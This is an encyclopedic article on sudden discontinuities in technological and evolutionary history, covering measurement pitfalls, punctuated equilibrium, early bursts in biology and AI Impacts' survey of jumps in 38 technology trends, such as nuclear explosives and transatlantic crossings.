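# Sudden discontinuities in technological and social evolution

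## What counts as a sudden change

A sudden discontinuity in technological or social evolution is an episode in which something that people make or do changes far more, in a short time, than its earlier history would suggest. Scholars had noticed long quiet periods and short bursts in human knowledge decades before palaeontologists proposed a similar theory for species (Duran-Nebreda, Bentley and colleagues, 2024, *On the multiscale dynamics of punctuated evolution*). The usual examples are stone tools, art, clothing, fire, farming and weapons. In some groups of animals, a burst of new forms was followed by *consolidation*, a phase in which few kinds survive and change becomes incremental. It is still unclear whether technologies, economies, societies and the abilities of AI systems follow the same course, partly because people use "sudden" to mean several different things.

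The answer matters for forecasting. A quantity's past trend is a decent guide to its future when growth is smooth, but if much of the growth comes in rare jumps, the trend will mislead forecasters just when a good forecast would be most useful. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, therefore began collecting historical cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Its researchers argue that advanced AI would be more likely to arrive early, shift power and be dangerous if it came in a large jump. In that case, they argue, research should focus more on preparation and warning signs, and less on predicting when present trends will reach human level. The essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* considers the parallel problem of whether economic growth over the next several centuries will hold steady, speed up radically or fall back toward zero.

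### Performance, variety and use

Performance is how good the best example is on a given measure, and the *frontier* is the best performance achieved so far. Variety is how many distinct kinds exist. Use is how many people adopt a technology or practice. Any of these can change suddenly while the others change slowly.

Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which removed seeds from cotton, probably increased the amount one person could clean in a day by more than expected from the earlier trend. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that US cotton production was rising as steeply before Whitney's gin as after it, and people kept using other ginning methods for at least sixty years. So there may have been a sudden change in performance without a matching one in total output or in the methods people used.

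A change can look abrupt to people in a market even though the engineering behind it advanced gradually. Levinthal (1998) argued in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* that the critical event is often the application of an existing technology to a new domain, using the history of wireless communication from Hertz's experiments to wireless telephony. Buyers in the new domain want different things and may have more money to spend, so a new form of the technology can develop there, spread into other markets and drive out older products.

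### The kinds of sudden change

A *discontinuity* is a single advance far above the extrapolated past trend. AI Impacts measures its size by how many years early the advance came. A *change in growth rate* is a lasting change in the slope of a trend, and it may or may not begin with a discontinuity. It often coincides with one. Grace found fairly sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the record temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year until a ceramic discovered in 1987 beat the trend by 140 years. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Land speed records show a change in growth rate with hardly any jump. Their rate of increase went from 1.8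 to 164 miles per hour a year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but AI Impacts found that no record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series.

Growth can also speed up continuously. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), a paper on AI, uses its title term only for cases where the growth rate itself accelerates, and distinguishes these from curves such as t·e^(kt). That curve grows faster than an ordinary exponential, but its proportional growth rate, k + 1/t, falls over time. The proportional growth rate of the hyperbola 1/(T − t) is also 1/(T − t), which rises without limit as t approaches T.

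A *radiation* is a rapid multiplication of distinct kinds from a common ancestor, often into newly available ways of living or uses. It increases variety but need not advance the frontier. *Stasis* is a long period in which the measured quantity hardly changes, and a *punctuated pattern* is stasis interrupted by short periods of concentrated change, whatever the cause. The name comes from punctuated equilibrium, Eldredge and Gould's theory that most change in form happens in brief episodes when species split. In *The many ways toward punctuated evolution*, Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues (2024) recommend separate names for the pattern and the theory, because tumours, viruses and computer simulations also show step-like change. They call the pattern "punctuated evolution", but their glossary includes feedback across several scales in the definition, and that cause should be established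 by evidence rather than assumed.

The last kind is the steep middle of a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. The same rule generates the whole curve, so the fast rise doesn't require a special event.

These labels overlap more than their definitions suggest. In a hypothetical example, a statistician records every ten years what share of a country's bakeries own a new type of oven.

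| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (%) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 96.4 | 98.8 |

A logistic curve fits these numbers almost perfectly because the ratio of bakeries with the oven to bakeries without it triples every decade throughout. On an ordinary chart the series also looks punctuated, since the share stays below 4% for twenty years, gains 86 points in the next fifty and then barely moves. A statistician with data only up to year 50 would report a lasting increase in the growth rate, from about a third of a point a year to two and a half, but later data would show that the increase was temporary.

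If the readings for years 30, 40 and 50 were lost, the record would jump from 3.6% in year 20 to 75% in year 60. A straight line through the first three readings rises by 0.16 percentage points a year and would not reach 75% until about 400 years after year 60, so the jump would count as an enormous discontinuity. An exponential curve through the same readings triples every decade and reaches 292% by year 60. A share cannot exceed 100%, but measured against that curve, the real figure is late. The table cannot show a radiation, because it counts bakeries and not kinds of oven.

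Different definitions can also lead to different conclusions when the data are complete. Under the rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, there is no discontinuity if a century passes without progress and then all the progress expected in that century arrives at once, because the new point falls on the old trend. A palaeontologist would describe the same data as a long period of stasis followed by a sudden change.

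"Gradual", the opposite of "sudden", has two meanings. The explainer *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* distinguishes gradual in mode from gradual in tempo, so a change can look fast on a geological scale and still be gradual in the way it happens.

### How measurement makes and hides bursts

Steady percentage growth always looks like a recent surge on a linear scale, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes. Whether a change looks sudden depends just as much on the baseline trend. AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities, each equal to ten to a hundred years of progress, in the record tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it used linear or exponential trends, and none when it used a hyperbola. The hyperbola is not obviously the better baseline, because it implied ships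 of unlimited size by the late 1860s, and because someone who picks a curve after seeing the data can fit almost any jump.

Coarse dating creates steps too. The data points for book production in Western Europe are fifty or a hundred years apart, and in such a noisy series some points will land a century ahead of the trend by chance. Grace found a jump when printing arrived, but the centuries around it had jumps of nearly the same size. The change in growth rate, from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43, stands out more. Coarse dating can also hide a burst. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues note that episodes of directional change in fossils are often too short for the record to resolve.

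Missing records can also make a change look sudden. Two obscure cotton gins, of 1747 and 1788, each seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts suspects that it lacks data on earlier machines. Its researchers sometimes refuse to score a data point for this reason. This skews the collection toward later dates, because it removes early candidates and keeps later ones. Most of the discontinuities in the collection fall after 1800, and Grace acknowledges that this may be a measurement effect.

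Whether a change looks sudden also depends on how broad the measure is. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. This was a sudden jump in the record for crossing the ocean, but not in aircraft speed. AI Impacts found only one advance in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 that equalled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and it came in 1956. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane already flew at about 30 miles per hour, which liners did not average until around 1909, but it could not cover the roughly 1,600 miles of open water. Years of small improvements in speed therefore showed up in the Atlantic record all at once, when aircraft gained enough range to make the crossing.

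### Rates and the length of the interval

A subtler distortion affects every comparison between ancient and modern change. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) tested the common belief that culture evolves faster than bodies do. He compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts, mostly from North American archaeology, with 503 rates of change in animal form, from living populations and fossils. The artefact rates tracked features such as the width of stone points, the thickness of pots and the length of longhouses.

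His unit was the darwin, |ln(x₂/x₁)|/Δt, where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the two dates and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. A pot wall that thins from 12 to 10 millimetres in a century changes at about 1,800 darwins. The raw averages were 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but they are not comparable, because rates fall as the interval of measurement lengthens. Perreault therefore fitted a mixed model, which allows for the fact that some studies supplied many rates and others few, to the logarithms of rate and interval:

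- artefacts: ln(rate) = 1.71 − 0.599 ln(Δt)
- animals: ln(rate) = −1.38 − 0.793 ln(Δt)

The animal slope is the artefact slope plus a further −0.194. The fitted lines give these typical values:

| Interval | Animals (darwins) | Artefacts (darwins) | Change in animals | Change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
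| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 6% | 42% |

Culture changes faster than animal form when both are measured over the same interval, and the gap widens as the interval lengthens. For the study of bursts, however, the effect of interval length matters more than the difference between culture and animal form. A typical artefact appears to change 63 times as fast over one year as over a thousand. Older remains usually have longer gaps between dated finds, so change in the distant past looks slower than recent change even if the underlying process is the same. Perreault found that measured rates decline with age (slope −0.253 on logarithmic scales), which means that evidence ten times as old gives rates about 44% lower. He attributes this decline "at least in part" to the interval effect, but his model of age has no term for interval, so it cannot show how large that part is.

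Researchers dispute why rates fall in this way. Perreault gives two reasons: long intervals average over reversals, and they include time after traits have reached limits and stopped changing. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time* (O’Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) argues that measurement error produces the pattern. The error is about as large for a short interval as for a long one, so dividing it by a short time yields a large spurious rate. O’Meara and Beaulieu randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals in five biological datasets and recovered nearly the same curves. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation, compared with an average of 85.6% for models fitted to shuffled data.

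Steady change in one direction would give a slope of 0, a random walk about −0.5, and pure measurement error −1. Perreault's slope of −0.6 for artefacts is too shallow for error alone and close to that of a random walk. This is only a rough guide, since O'Meara and Beaulieu found that comparing slopes with −1 identifies the true trend less accurately than modelling the error directly. Either way, raw rates measured over unequal intervals are not comparable.

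Modern culture looks less exceptional when researchers measure change over decades. Inside Science described a comparison in which American pop songs, nineteenth-century novels, medical articles and car models changed at about the same rate as a dozen animal populations, including Darwin's finches. But Scientific American noted that biologists had studied these animals in the hope of seeing evolution happen within decades, and that they probably represent the upper limit of organic change.

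Perreault warns that his sample may be missing the fastest changes because he included only populations that stayed in one place. He did this because an archaeologist who finds a very different style of pot often cannot tell whether the potters changed their habits or other people moved in. He also doubts whether the sizes of artefacts can stand in for institutions, social norms or the performance of information technology.

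### What a claim of suddenness has to show

Anyone who claims that a history ran in bursts should define a burst before looking at the data. AI Impacts lists eight possible measures for the cotton gin alone, from output per worker per day to the number of injuries, and a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the data will probably find one that jumps. AI Impacts acknowledges a related weakness in its own collection, which is that its researchers picked trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps.

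The claim also needs a rival, some gradual or random model that the bursts have to beat. For a trait z, Duran-Nebreda and colleagues describe one equation that covers several:

dz = α(θ − z)dt + σdW

Here θ is the best value of the trait, α is the strength of the pull toward it, and σdW is a random shock. If z starts near θ, the result is stasis. If α is zero, the trait wanders as a random walk. Replacing the pull with a constant push, μdt, gives directional change, and letting θ shift abruptly gives a punctuated pattern. The punctuated version has more parameters and so fits data more easily, which a fair test must allow for. A survey of 251 fossil sequences, cited in the same source, found directional change in only 5%, with the rest split about evenly between stasis and random walks. This is evidence against steady progress as the usual pattern, but it does not establish bursts in the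 other 95%, because a random walk can change quickly for a while without any event causing it.

Finally, a sudden change should have a mechanism, which is the most important requirement for forecasting. The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped because aircraft became able to fly far enough to make the trip. Someone in 1910 who understood this could have tracked aircraft range and expected a leap in crossing speed once it neared 1,600 miles, which they could not have predicted from the speeds of ocean liners.

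## Radiations in the history of life

The best-known bursts in the history of life are the spread of animal body plans in the Cambrian period and the spread of mammals after the dinosaurs died out. Comparisons between technology and evolution often draw on one or the other. Few biologists doubt that both happened, but they disagree about how often such bursts occur and what causes them.

### The Cambrian animals and the mammals

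The Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago. Over roughly the next 20 million years, most of the main groups of animals alive today left their first clear fossils, including arthropods, molluscs and chordates, the group that includes vertebrates. Trilobites appear about 521 million years ago, and the Chengjiang beds in China, about three million years younger, preserve a varied community of soft-bodied animals. But burrows and a few body fossils show that animals lived before the Cambrian, and estimates from the genes of living animals put many of the splits between groups earlier still. Shells and skeletons also preserve far better than soft tissue, so part of the apparent burst may reflect animals evolving hard parts that fossilise more easily.

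Researchers have proposed several triggers for the burst. More oxygen in the sea would have allowed larger and more active animals. Predators would have favoured prey with shells, and armoured prey would in turn have favoured stronger predators. Burrowing animals churned up the sea floor and made new habitats there. The genes that lay out an animal's body had to exist first, but they seem to be older than the burst and so can't explain its timing on their own. These proposals are compatible, since oxygen could have limited how early the burst began while predation affected how fast it proceeded.

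The radiation of mammals has a much clearer starting point. A meteorite struck near the Yucatán Peninsula 66 million years ago, and about 75% of plant and animal species died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues link the rapid emergence of mammals to the habitats this extinction opened. Keller-Schmidt and Klemm (2018), in *A model of macro-evolution as a branching process based on innovations*, date mammals' specialised chewing teeth to about 200 million years ago and credit those teeth with letting mammals diversify into very different diets. If both accounts are right, mammals had these teeth for more than 130 million years before the extinction gave them their largest opportunity to diversify.

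The evidence for faster evolution depends on what researchers count. *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism* (2022) counts episodes of directional change across the mammal family tree. The total grows roughly exponentially because the number of lineages does too, while the rate stays close to 0.125 episodes per lineage throughout. The rate is only slightly higher early on and near the end.

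### Ecological opportunity

The usual explanation for radiations comes from the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who wrote about them in the 1940s and 1950s. He argued that much of life's diversity arose when a lineage entered a new "adaptive zone", a set of similar ways of living that the lineage could reach and that no competitor occupied. With few rivals, variants that would lose out elsewhere survive, and their descendants specialise. As the zone fills, new forms face established competitors and change slows. *Ecological opportunity* is access to such unoccupied ways of living. It can arise when an extinction removes the previous occupants, when a lineage reaches new territory, as the finches of the Galápagos Islands did, or when it evolves a new feature, such as the mammals' teeth.

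This explanation predicts a burst followed by a slowdown, but the burst could be in the number of species or in the range of body forms, which biologists call disparity, and the two can change separately. For example, a lake with forty fish species that differ in little besides colour would have more species but less disparity than a lake with five species that include a large predator, an algae scraper and a snail crusher. In *Early Bursts of Body Size and Shape Evolution Are Rare*, Harmon, Losos and colleagues (2010) note that studies of living groups commonly find slowdowns in the formation of new species, but they found that slowdowns in the evolution of bodies are uncommon.

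### Punctuated equilibrium

In 1972, Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that missing intermediate fossils are evidence about how species form. Palaeontologists at the time expected one species to turn into the next through a long series of intermediates, and they blamed missing ones on gaps in the rocks. Eldredge and Gould started from how biologists thought new species form, which is that a small population becomes cut off from the rest of its species, often at the edge of the range. Because it is small and isolated, it can change in a time that is short by geological standards. It also leaves few fossils, and those lie outside the area where most of the parent species lived. If the new species later spreads into that area, a palaeontologist digging there will find the old form in layer after layer and then, abruptly, the new one. They argued that even a more complete rock record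 at that site would not contain the intermediates.

The argument also requires species to stay much the same between splits. Eldredge and Gould first attributed this stasis to constraints on how organisms develop, but both later found that explanation inadequate. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues, who include Eldredge, now emphasise geography. Populations of one species change in different directions in different places, but movement between them blends these changes away. When a population splits off as a new species, the blending ends and its new traits can last. Long-term trends then depend mostly on which species survive and split, because change within a species rarely accumulates.

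Punctuated equilibrium and adaptive radiation are therefore separate claims. *Approaches to Macroevolution* sorts evolutionary change by tempo, which may be steady or punctuated, and by whether it happens when a lineage splits or within an unbranched lineage. Punctuated equilibrium combines punctuated tempo with splitting, and the fossil record also contains examples of the other combinations. A lineage that split once every five million years, with a burst of change each time, would fit Eldredge and Gould's theory without being a radiation, because distinct kinds would accumulate slowly. If fifty lineages branched from one ancestor in quick succession and then changed steadily, that would be a radiation without punctuated equilibrium.

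### Do bodies evolve fastest early on?

Harmon and colleagues tested the idea that bodies evolve fastest early in a group's history on 49 groups of animals. Their sample included celebrated radiations, such as the Galápagos finches, the anole lizards of the Caribbean and the cichlid fish of African lakes. They had a dated family tree and body sizes for every group, and a measure of shape for 39. They compared three models:

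- a random walk, in which differences build up at a constant rate σ²
- a random walk with a pull toward one best value, like the α(θ − z) term in the equation for fossil traits
- an early burst, in which the rate is σ₀²e^(rt) and r is negative, so evolution slows exponentially

All the measurements came from living species, but the models predict different patterns among them. If most change came early, species that separated recently should resemble each other, and the large differences should be between the oldest branches. If species are pulled toward one value, those that separated recently can differ nearly as much as species across the whole group do.

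Among the 38 groups with at least ten species, the random walk fit body size best in 25, the pull toward one value in 12 and the early burst in one, the monitor lizards. For shape, the counts were 14, 14 and one among 29 groups. Even in the two groups where the early burst fit best, its support was weak, with 63% of the statistical weight for monitor lizards' size and 61% for the shape of a family of legless lizards. In case they had chosen the wrong level of the family tree, Harmon and colleagues also tested every subgroup with ten or more species. The early burst fit best in 10 of 284 cases for size and 5 of 205 for shape.

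They also joined smaller trees into larger ones and found an exception. Across 236 bird species, the early-burst model received 98% of the weight, with r at −0.05 per million years, which means the rate of change halved about every 14 million years. A burst can apparently show up in a large group even when it is undetectable in the smaller groups within that group.

Several objections weaken the general result. The test detects early bursts much less reliably than a pull toward one value, although Harmon and colleagues reply that early bursts, if common, should still have appeared in so large a sample. *From Dinosaurs to Modern Bird Diversity* adds that evolution may slow as species accumulate rather than simply as time passes. Some groups from the same sample show a slowdown when researchers measure the rate of evolution against the number of species. Age may matter too, because Darwin's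 finches are about 2.3 million years old, while the groups in the sample average about 24 million.

Body size may also be the wrong trait to measure, since it tracks ecological differences only weakly in many groups, according to *Topographically distinct adaptive landscapes for teeth skeletons and size*. New niches also need not all become available at the start. *The multi-peak adaptive landscape of crocodylomorph body size evolution*, a study of crocodiles and their extinct relatives, found little support for an early burst but notes that the animals could still have filled vacant niches as they appeared.

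The most serious objection to Harmon's result comes from fossils. *Mixed evidence for early bursts of morphological evolution in extant clades* (Puttick, 2018) notes that studies of fossils often find early bursts, while studies of living species seldom do. Extinction could explain the difference. If a group produced twenty body forms early on and only three have living descendants, a test that uses only living species will miss most of the burst. Harmon's result is therefore better evidence that early bursts are rarely detectable in the sizes of living species than that they rarely happened.

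### What fossil lineages show

Fossil sequences show change within single lineages more directly. *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis* (Hunt, 2007) found directional change in only 5% of 251 sequences. The sequences came from 53 lineages, so they are not 251 independent tests, and some contained as few as six samples. *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015) added models with jumps and with shifts from one mode of change to another. The share of directional change rose to 13%, which Hunt and colleagues attribute to a method that detects noisy trends better. Stasis still occurred at some point in 63% of lineages. For sequences with many samples, the more complex models were overwhelmingly favored.

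Hunt and colleagues found that different traits in the same sequence shifted at different times. This fits poorly with Eldredge and Gould's view that most change happens in one brief episode when a species splits, since the traits should then tend to shift together. Hunt and colleagues also simulated traits that simply adapted to changing temperatures, and the simulation reproduced important features of the fossil data, including the prevalence of stasis. Natural selection in an unstable climate can therefore leave a fossil record that seems to show little change.

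The remaining sequences mostly resembled random walks. This pattern doesn't identify the cause of the change, because it can result from either genetic drift, the chance rise and fall of gene variants, or natural selection that keeps changing direction. For the living groups in their own sample, Harmon and colleagues calculated that drift could account for the average rate of change in body size only if about 300,000 animals were contributing to each generation, well above the usual figure for wild species. Body size has therefore changed more slowly than it normally would under drift alone, so something must be limiting or reversing the changes.

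The fossil classifications may be unreliable. *Identification of the Mode of Evolution in Incomplete Carbonate Successions* simulates evolving traits as limestone deposits would record them. Neighbouring samples could be less than a thousand years apart or, across a gap, more than half a million. Long gaps made steady directional change look punctuated but did not affect stasis. The standard tests supported the correct model only weakly, even for long sequences without gaps. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that Hunt's model of directional change can overestimate or underestimate the trend, because measurement error makes it hard to tell how much the steps vary.

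So the evidence for stasis is stronger than the evidence for the jumps that interrupt it. But even stasis may be less typical than it looks. De Lisle and colleagues suggest that the species available for study are those that happened to live under relatively stable conditions. Species that faced rapid change may have died out before leaving a long record.

### Bursts without a special cause

Some theorists have asked whether bursts need a trigger. In 1993 the physicists Per Bak and Kim Sneppen proposed a model in which bursts arise from the connections between species. The model places species in a ring and gives each a random fitness between 0 and 1. At every step, it replaces the fitness values of the least fit species and its two neighbours with new random numbers. Low values gradually disappear until nearly every species has a fitness above about 0.67.

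After that, change comes in avalanches. Replacing one species may give a neighbour a low value, so that the neighbour is replaced next, which disturbs others in turn. Most avalanches stop quickly, but a few spread through much of the ring. Their sizes follow a power law, so a tenfold increase in size always makes an avalanche rarer by the same factor. This distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Large avalanches begin in the same way as small ones, so it would be a mistake to look for a large cause.

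The sizes of fossil extinctions since the Cambrian also have a heavy-tailed distribution, but external shocks of widely varying strength could produce one too. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues report the further criticism that many avalanche models treat a sudden loss of species as internal to the ecosystem, although it is an external catastrophe for the surrounding organisms.

*Punctuated equilibrium as the default mode of evolution of large populations* (Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2020) drops the interacting species and models a single population of N individuals on a fitness landscape, an imaginary surface where each position is a genetic type and height represents reproductive success. The population tends to sit near a saddle point, which resembles a mountain pass. Most steps from it lead down, but at least one leads up. In a landscape with many dimensions, saddle points far outnumber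 peaks, because a peak has to be the highest point in every direction.

Let k be the number of helpful mutations within reach and λ the rate at which each occurs. A helpful mutation then appears about once in every 1/(kλN) generations. Many die out by chance, but one that survives spreads along a logistic curve:

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)

Here x is the share of the population that carries the mutation and s is its advantage. The takeover time grows only with the logarithm of N. For example, if a helpful mutation with a 10% advantage appears once in 100,000 generations in a population of 100,000, it spreads from one individual to all but one in 2·ln(99,999)/0.1, or about 230 generations. The population is therefore in transition less than 0.3% of the time, even though the environment never changes and no species splits.

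This works only if helpful mutations are rare. Bakhtin and colleagues estimate that harmful mutations must outnumber them by a factor of at least N. They consider this realistic for well-adapted animals, where it allows up to about 1,000 helpful mutations among some 190 million possible changes to proteins. Stasis breaks down in very small populations, when mutation rates rise sharply, or when a change in the landscape makes many mutations helpful at once. Ecological opportunity would be a change of this last kind, raising k and shortening the long waits between improvements.

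The model explains genes more convincingly than fossils. A takeover lasting a few hundred generations is usually too short to show in the fossil record, and a single mutation may barely alter a skeleton. To a palaeontologist, many small successive takeovers could look like a smooth trend or a random walk. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the underlying process is punctuated even when the visible form of a species stays the same. The model's population never splits, so the punctuated pattern it produces does not support Eldredge and Gould's claim about when species change.

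### Telling the explanations apart

All of these explanations can fit the same chart of one trait over time, but they differ on where bursts should occur and what should accompany them.

| Explanation | Where bursts should fall | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological opportunity | Soon after an opening that researchers can date independently | New forms take up the vacant ways of living, and change slows as these fill |
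| Punctuated equilibrium | When species split | Little lasting change in lineages that do not split |
| Avalanches | In species that depend on one another, one after the next | Power-law sizes, with no larger trigger for larger bursts |
| Saddle points | In single populations, at irregular intervals | Shorter waits where populations are larger or helpful mutations commoner |

In finely dated fossil records, many unrelated lineages often change at the same time, which suggests that the environment plays a large part. But a climatic shock can also set off the internal processes that theorists model separately. During a cold period about 422 million years ago, the numbers of conodonts, small eel-like animals, fell to between a hundredth and a thousandth of their usual level. A collapse on that scale makes genetic drift and isolation stronger.

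Punctuated equilibrium is also hard to test because palaeontologists recognise extinct species by their form. They will often name a new species when they see an abrupt change in form, so bursts of change will coincide with splits between species partly by definition. They miss splits between species that look alike, which hides cases where a split brought no change in form.

Duran-Nebreda and colleagues propose looking at the variation in a trait as well as its average. In their simulations, when individuals with common traits had an advantage, the average hardly moved during stasis while the variation around it grew. When common traits had no such advantage and the jumps came from the shape of the landscape, variation stayed roughly constant. Few fossil sites have enough specimens to test for this difference.

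The shape of evolutionary trees is another clue to whether innovations cause bursts of new species. In Keller-Schmidt and Klemm's model, a rare innovation sets off a burst as the new feature combines with older ones. A species with three features that gains a fourth can produce a cluster of eight species, one for each combination of the older features that its descendants keep or lose. The resulting trees are lopsided. The average number of branchings between the root and a living species grows as (log n)² for n species, compared with log n when every species is equally likely to split. Keller-Schmidt and Klemm compared three models with 5,087 published trees, and theirs matched most closely. But a model in which young species split more often than old ones also produces (log n)² growth, so lopsided trees do not prove that innovations caused the bursts.

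### What a technological or social radiation would have to show

The first requirement for calling a group of new products a radiation is that they descend from a common ancestor. Evidence of copying or modification should establish that descent, not resemblance alone. This also applies to comparisons of AI architectures with fossils.

The number of distinct kinds must then grow faster than ordinary branching would explain. The mammal tree shows how easily ordinary branching can be mistaken for faster growth, because a constant rate per lineage produced an exponential total. If ten workshops each introduce one new design a year, and later a hundred do, the annual number of new designs rises tenfold without any workshop becoming more inventive. The kinds should also differ in form or use, so variety must be measured separately from the number of models on sale.

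Researchers who make claims about the cause of a burst need evidence of an opening, such as a new material, a new market or the collapse of an established competitor. They should date the opening independently of the burst, since otherwise they can always find one just before it. They should also compare it with similar openings that no burst followed. To show that splitting itself speeds up change, as some researchers have argued for languages, they would have to compare lineages that split with lineages that didn't.

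To show that consolidation came later, researchers need records of the designs that failed. Historians of technology can have an advantage over biologists because patents, catalogues and museum collections preserve designs that left no descendants. A study that traced only the designs still in use would have the same main weakness as the tests on living animals, and could miss a burst in which most of the new kinds disappeared.

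## Jumps in 38 technology trends

The main attempt to count jumps in technology is an investigation that AI Impacts ran between 2015 and 2020. It collected records in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages. These records mostly measure the frontier rather than variety, so they can show whether technologies advance in jumps but not whether the jumps set off radiations.

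### Years ahead of trend

AI Impacts uses the past rate of progress to calculate how many years early an advance came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so that it should now stand at 610. If a new machine reaches 800, it is 190 units above the expected value. At 2 units a year those 190 units would have taken 95 years, so the advance came 95 years early. For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation works with logarithms:

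years early = (ln x₂ − ln x₁)/g − (t₂ − t₁)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the old and new records, t₁ and t₂ are their dates, and g is the past yearly growth rate.

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes it possible to compare buildings with explosives, but it also makes jumps in slow trends look larger. A 20% improvement is about 180 years of progress if the record had been growing by 0.1% a year, and less than two years if it had been growing by 10%.

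AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of past progress and large if it is worth at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged the past trend clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

### The count

The researchers found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can set records in several overlapping trends. The transatlantic flight of 1919, for example, counts once for carrying passengers and once for carrying a military payload.

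| Event | Date | Record | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude of an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
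| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The pyramids come closest to a punctuated pattern. In the figures Grace used, the height of the tallest structure rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years. Djoser's pyramid then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century four more pyramids had each broken the record, raising it to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

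Large robust jumps were rare. On average, a trend had one per thousand years, and only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. But they accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend. Of the 38 trends, 26 had no such jumps, while in the other 12 they accounted for 38% of progress.

### Nuclear weapons and a new source of energy

The nuclear bomb was further ahead of its trend than anything else on the list. The trend is in relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of weight of an explosive. By Grace's rounded figures, relative effectiveness rose from about 0.5 to 2 in the thousand years before 1945, doubling every 500 years. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, reached about 4,500. That increase is just over eleven doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic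 trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and puts the jump at around 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, offered a two-part explanation. The first part is that nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. In her table, the chemical store with the most energy per kilogram is compressed hydrogen, at 142 megajoules, while the nuclear store with the least is tritium, at more than 580,000.

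A richer source of energy doesn't necessarily cause a jump, because the first devices to use it might waste nearly all of it. The first turbojet cars to beat cars with piston engines were only a little faster, and later ones improved on them. Grace also argues that nuclear bombs could not have started out that weak. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and with less than that, too many neutrons escape for the bomb to explode.

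A commenter on the essay objected that feeble bombs are possible. Low-grade plutonium can produce a "fizzle", in which the bomb blows itself apart before releasing much energy, and the United States later built a weapon with a yield of only 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that such a weapon looks much less feeble per unit of weight, and asked whether a weak bomb would have been any easier to make in the 1940s.

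In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022), who worked on the AI Impacts collection, suspects that it would have been. He argues that the first version of a new technology is almost always nearly useless, and treats the bomb as the clearest exception. Its builders had to produce a working weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. Without those constraints, he thinks, they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. The gap in energy therefore made a very large jump likely at some point, and the war helps explain why the first bomb was already usable.

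The jump is not visible in cost. In 2014 dollars, an additional early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost roughly $10,400 per ton. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison somewhat favors TNT, because its price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, and AI Impacts had no long series of prices to calculate a trend from.

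Grace guesses that the bomb could have been much cheaper, but that a country at war kept paying to get it sooner until it cost about as much as the alternatives. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a more general reason, that people care more about an explosion's cost than the explosive's weight, so they search harder for ways to cut the cost and find many small improvements.

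### Crossing the Atlantic

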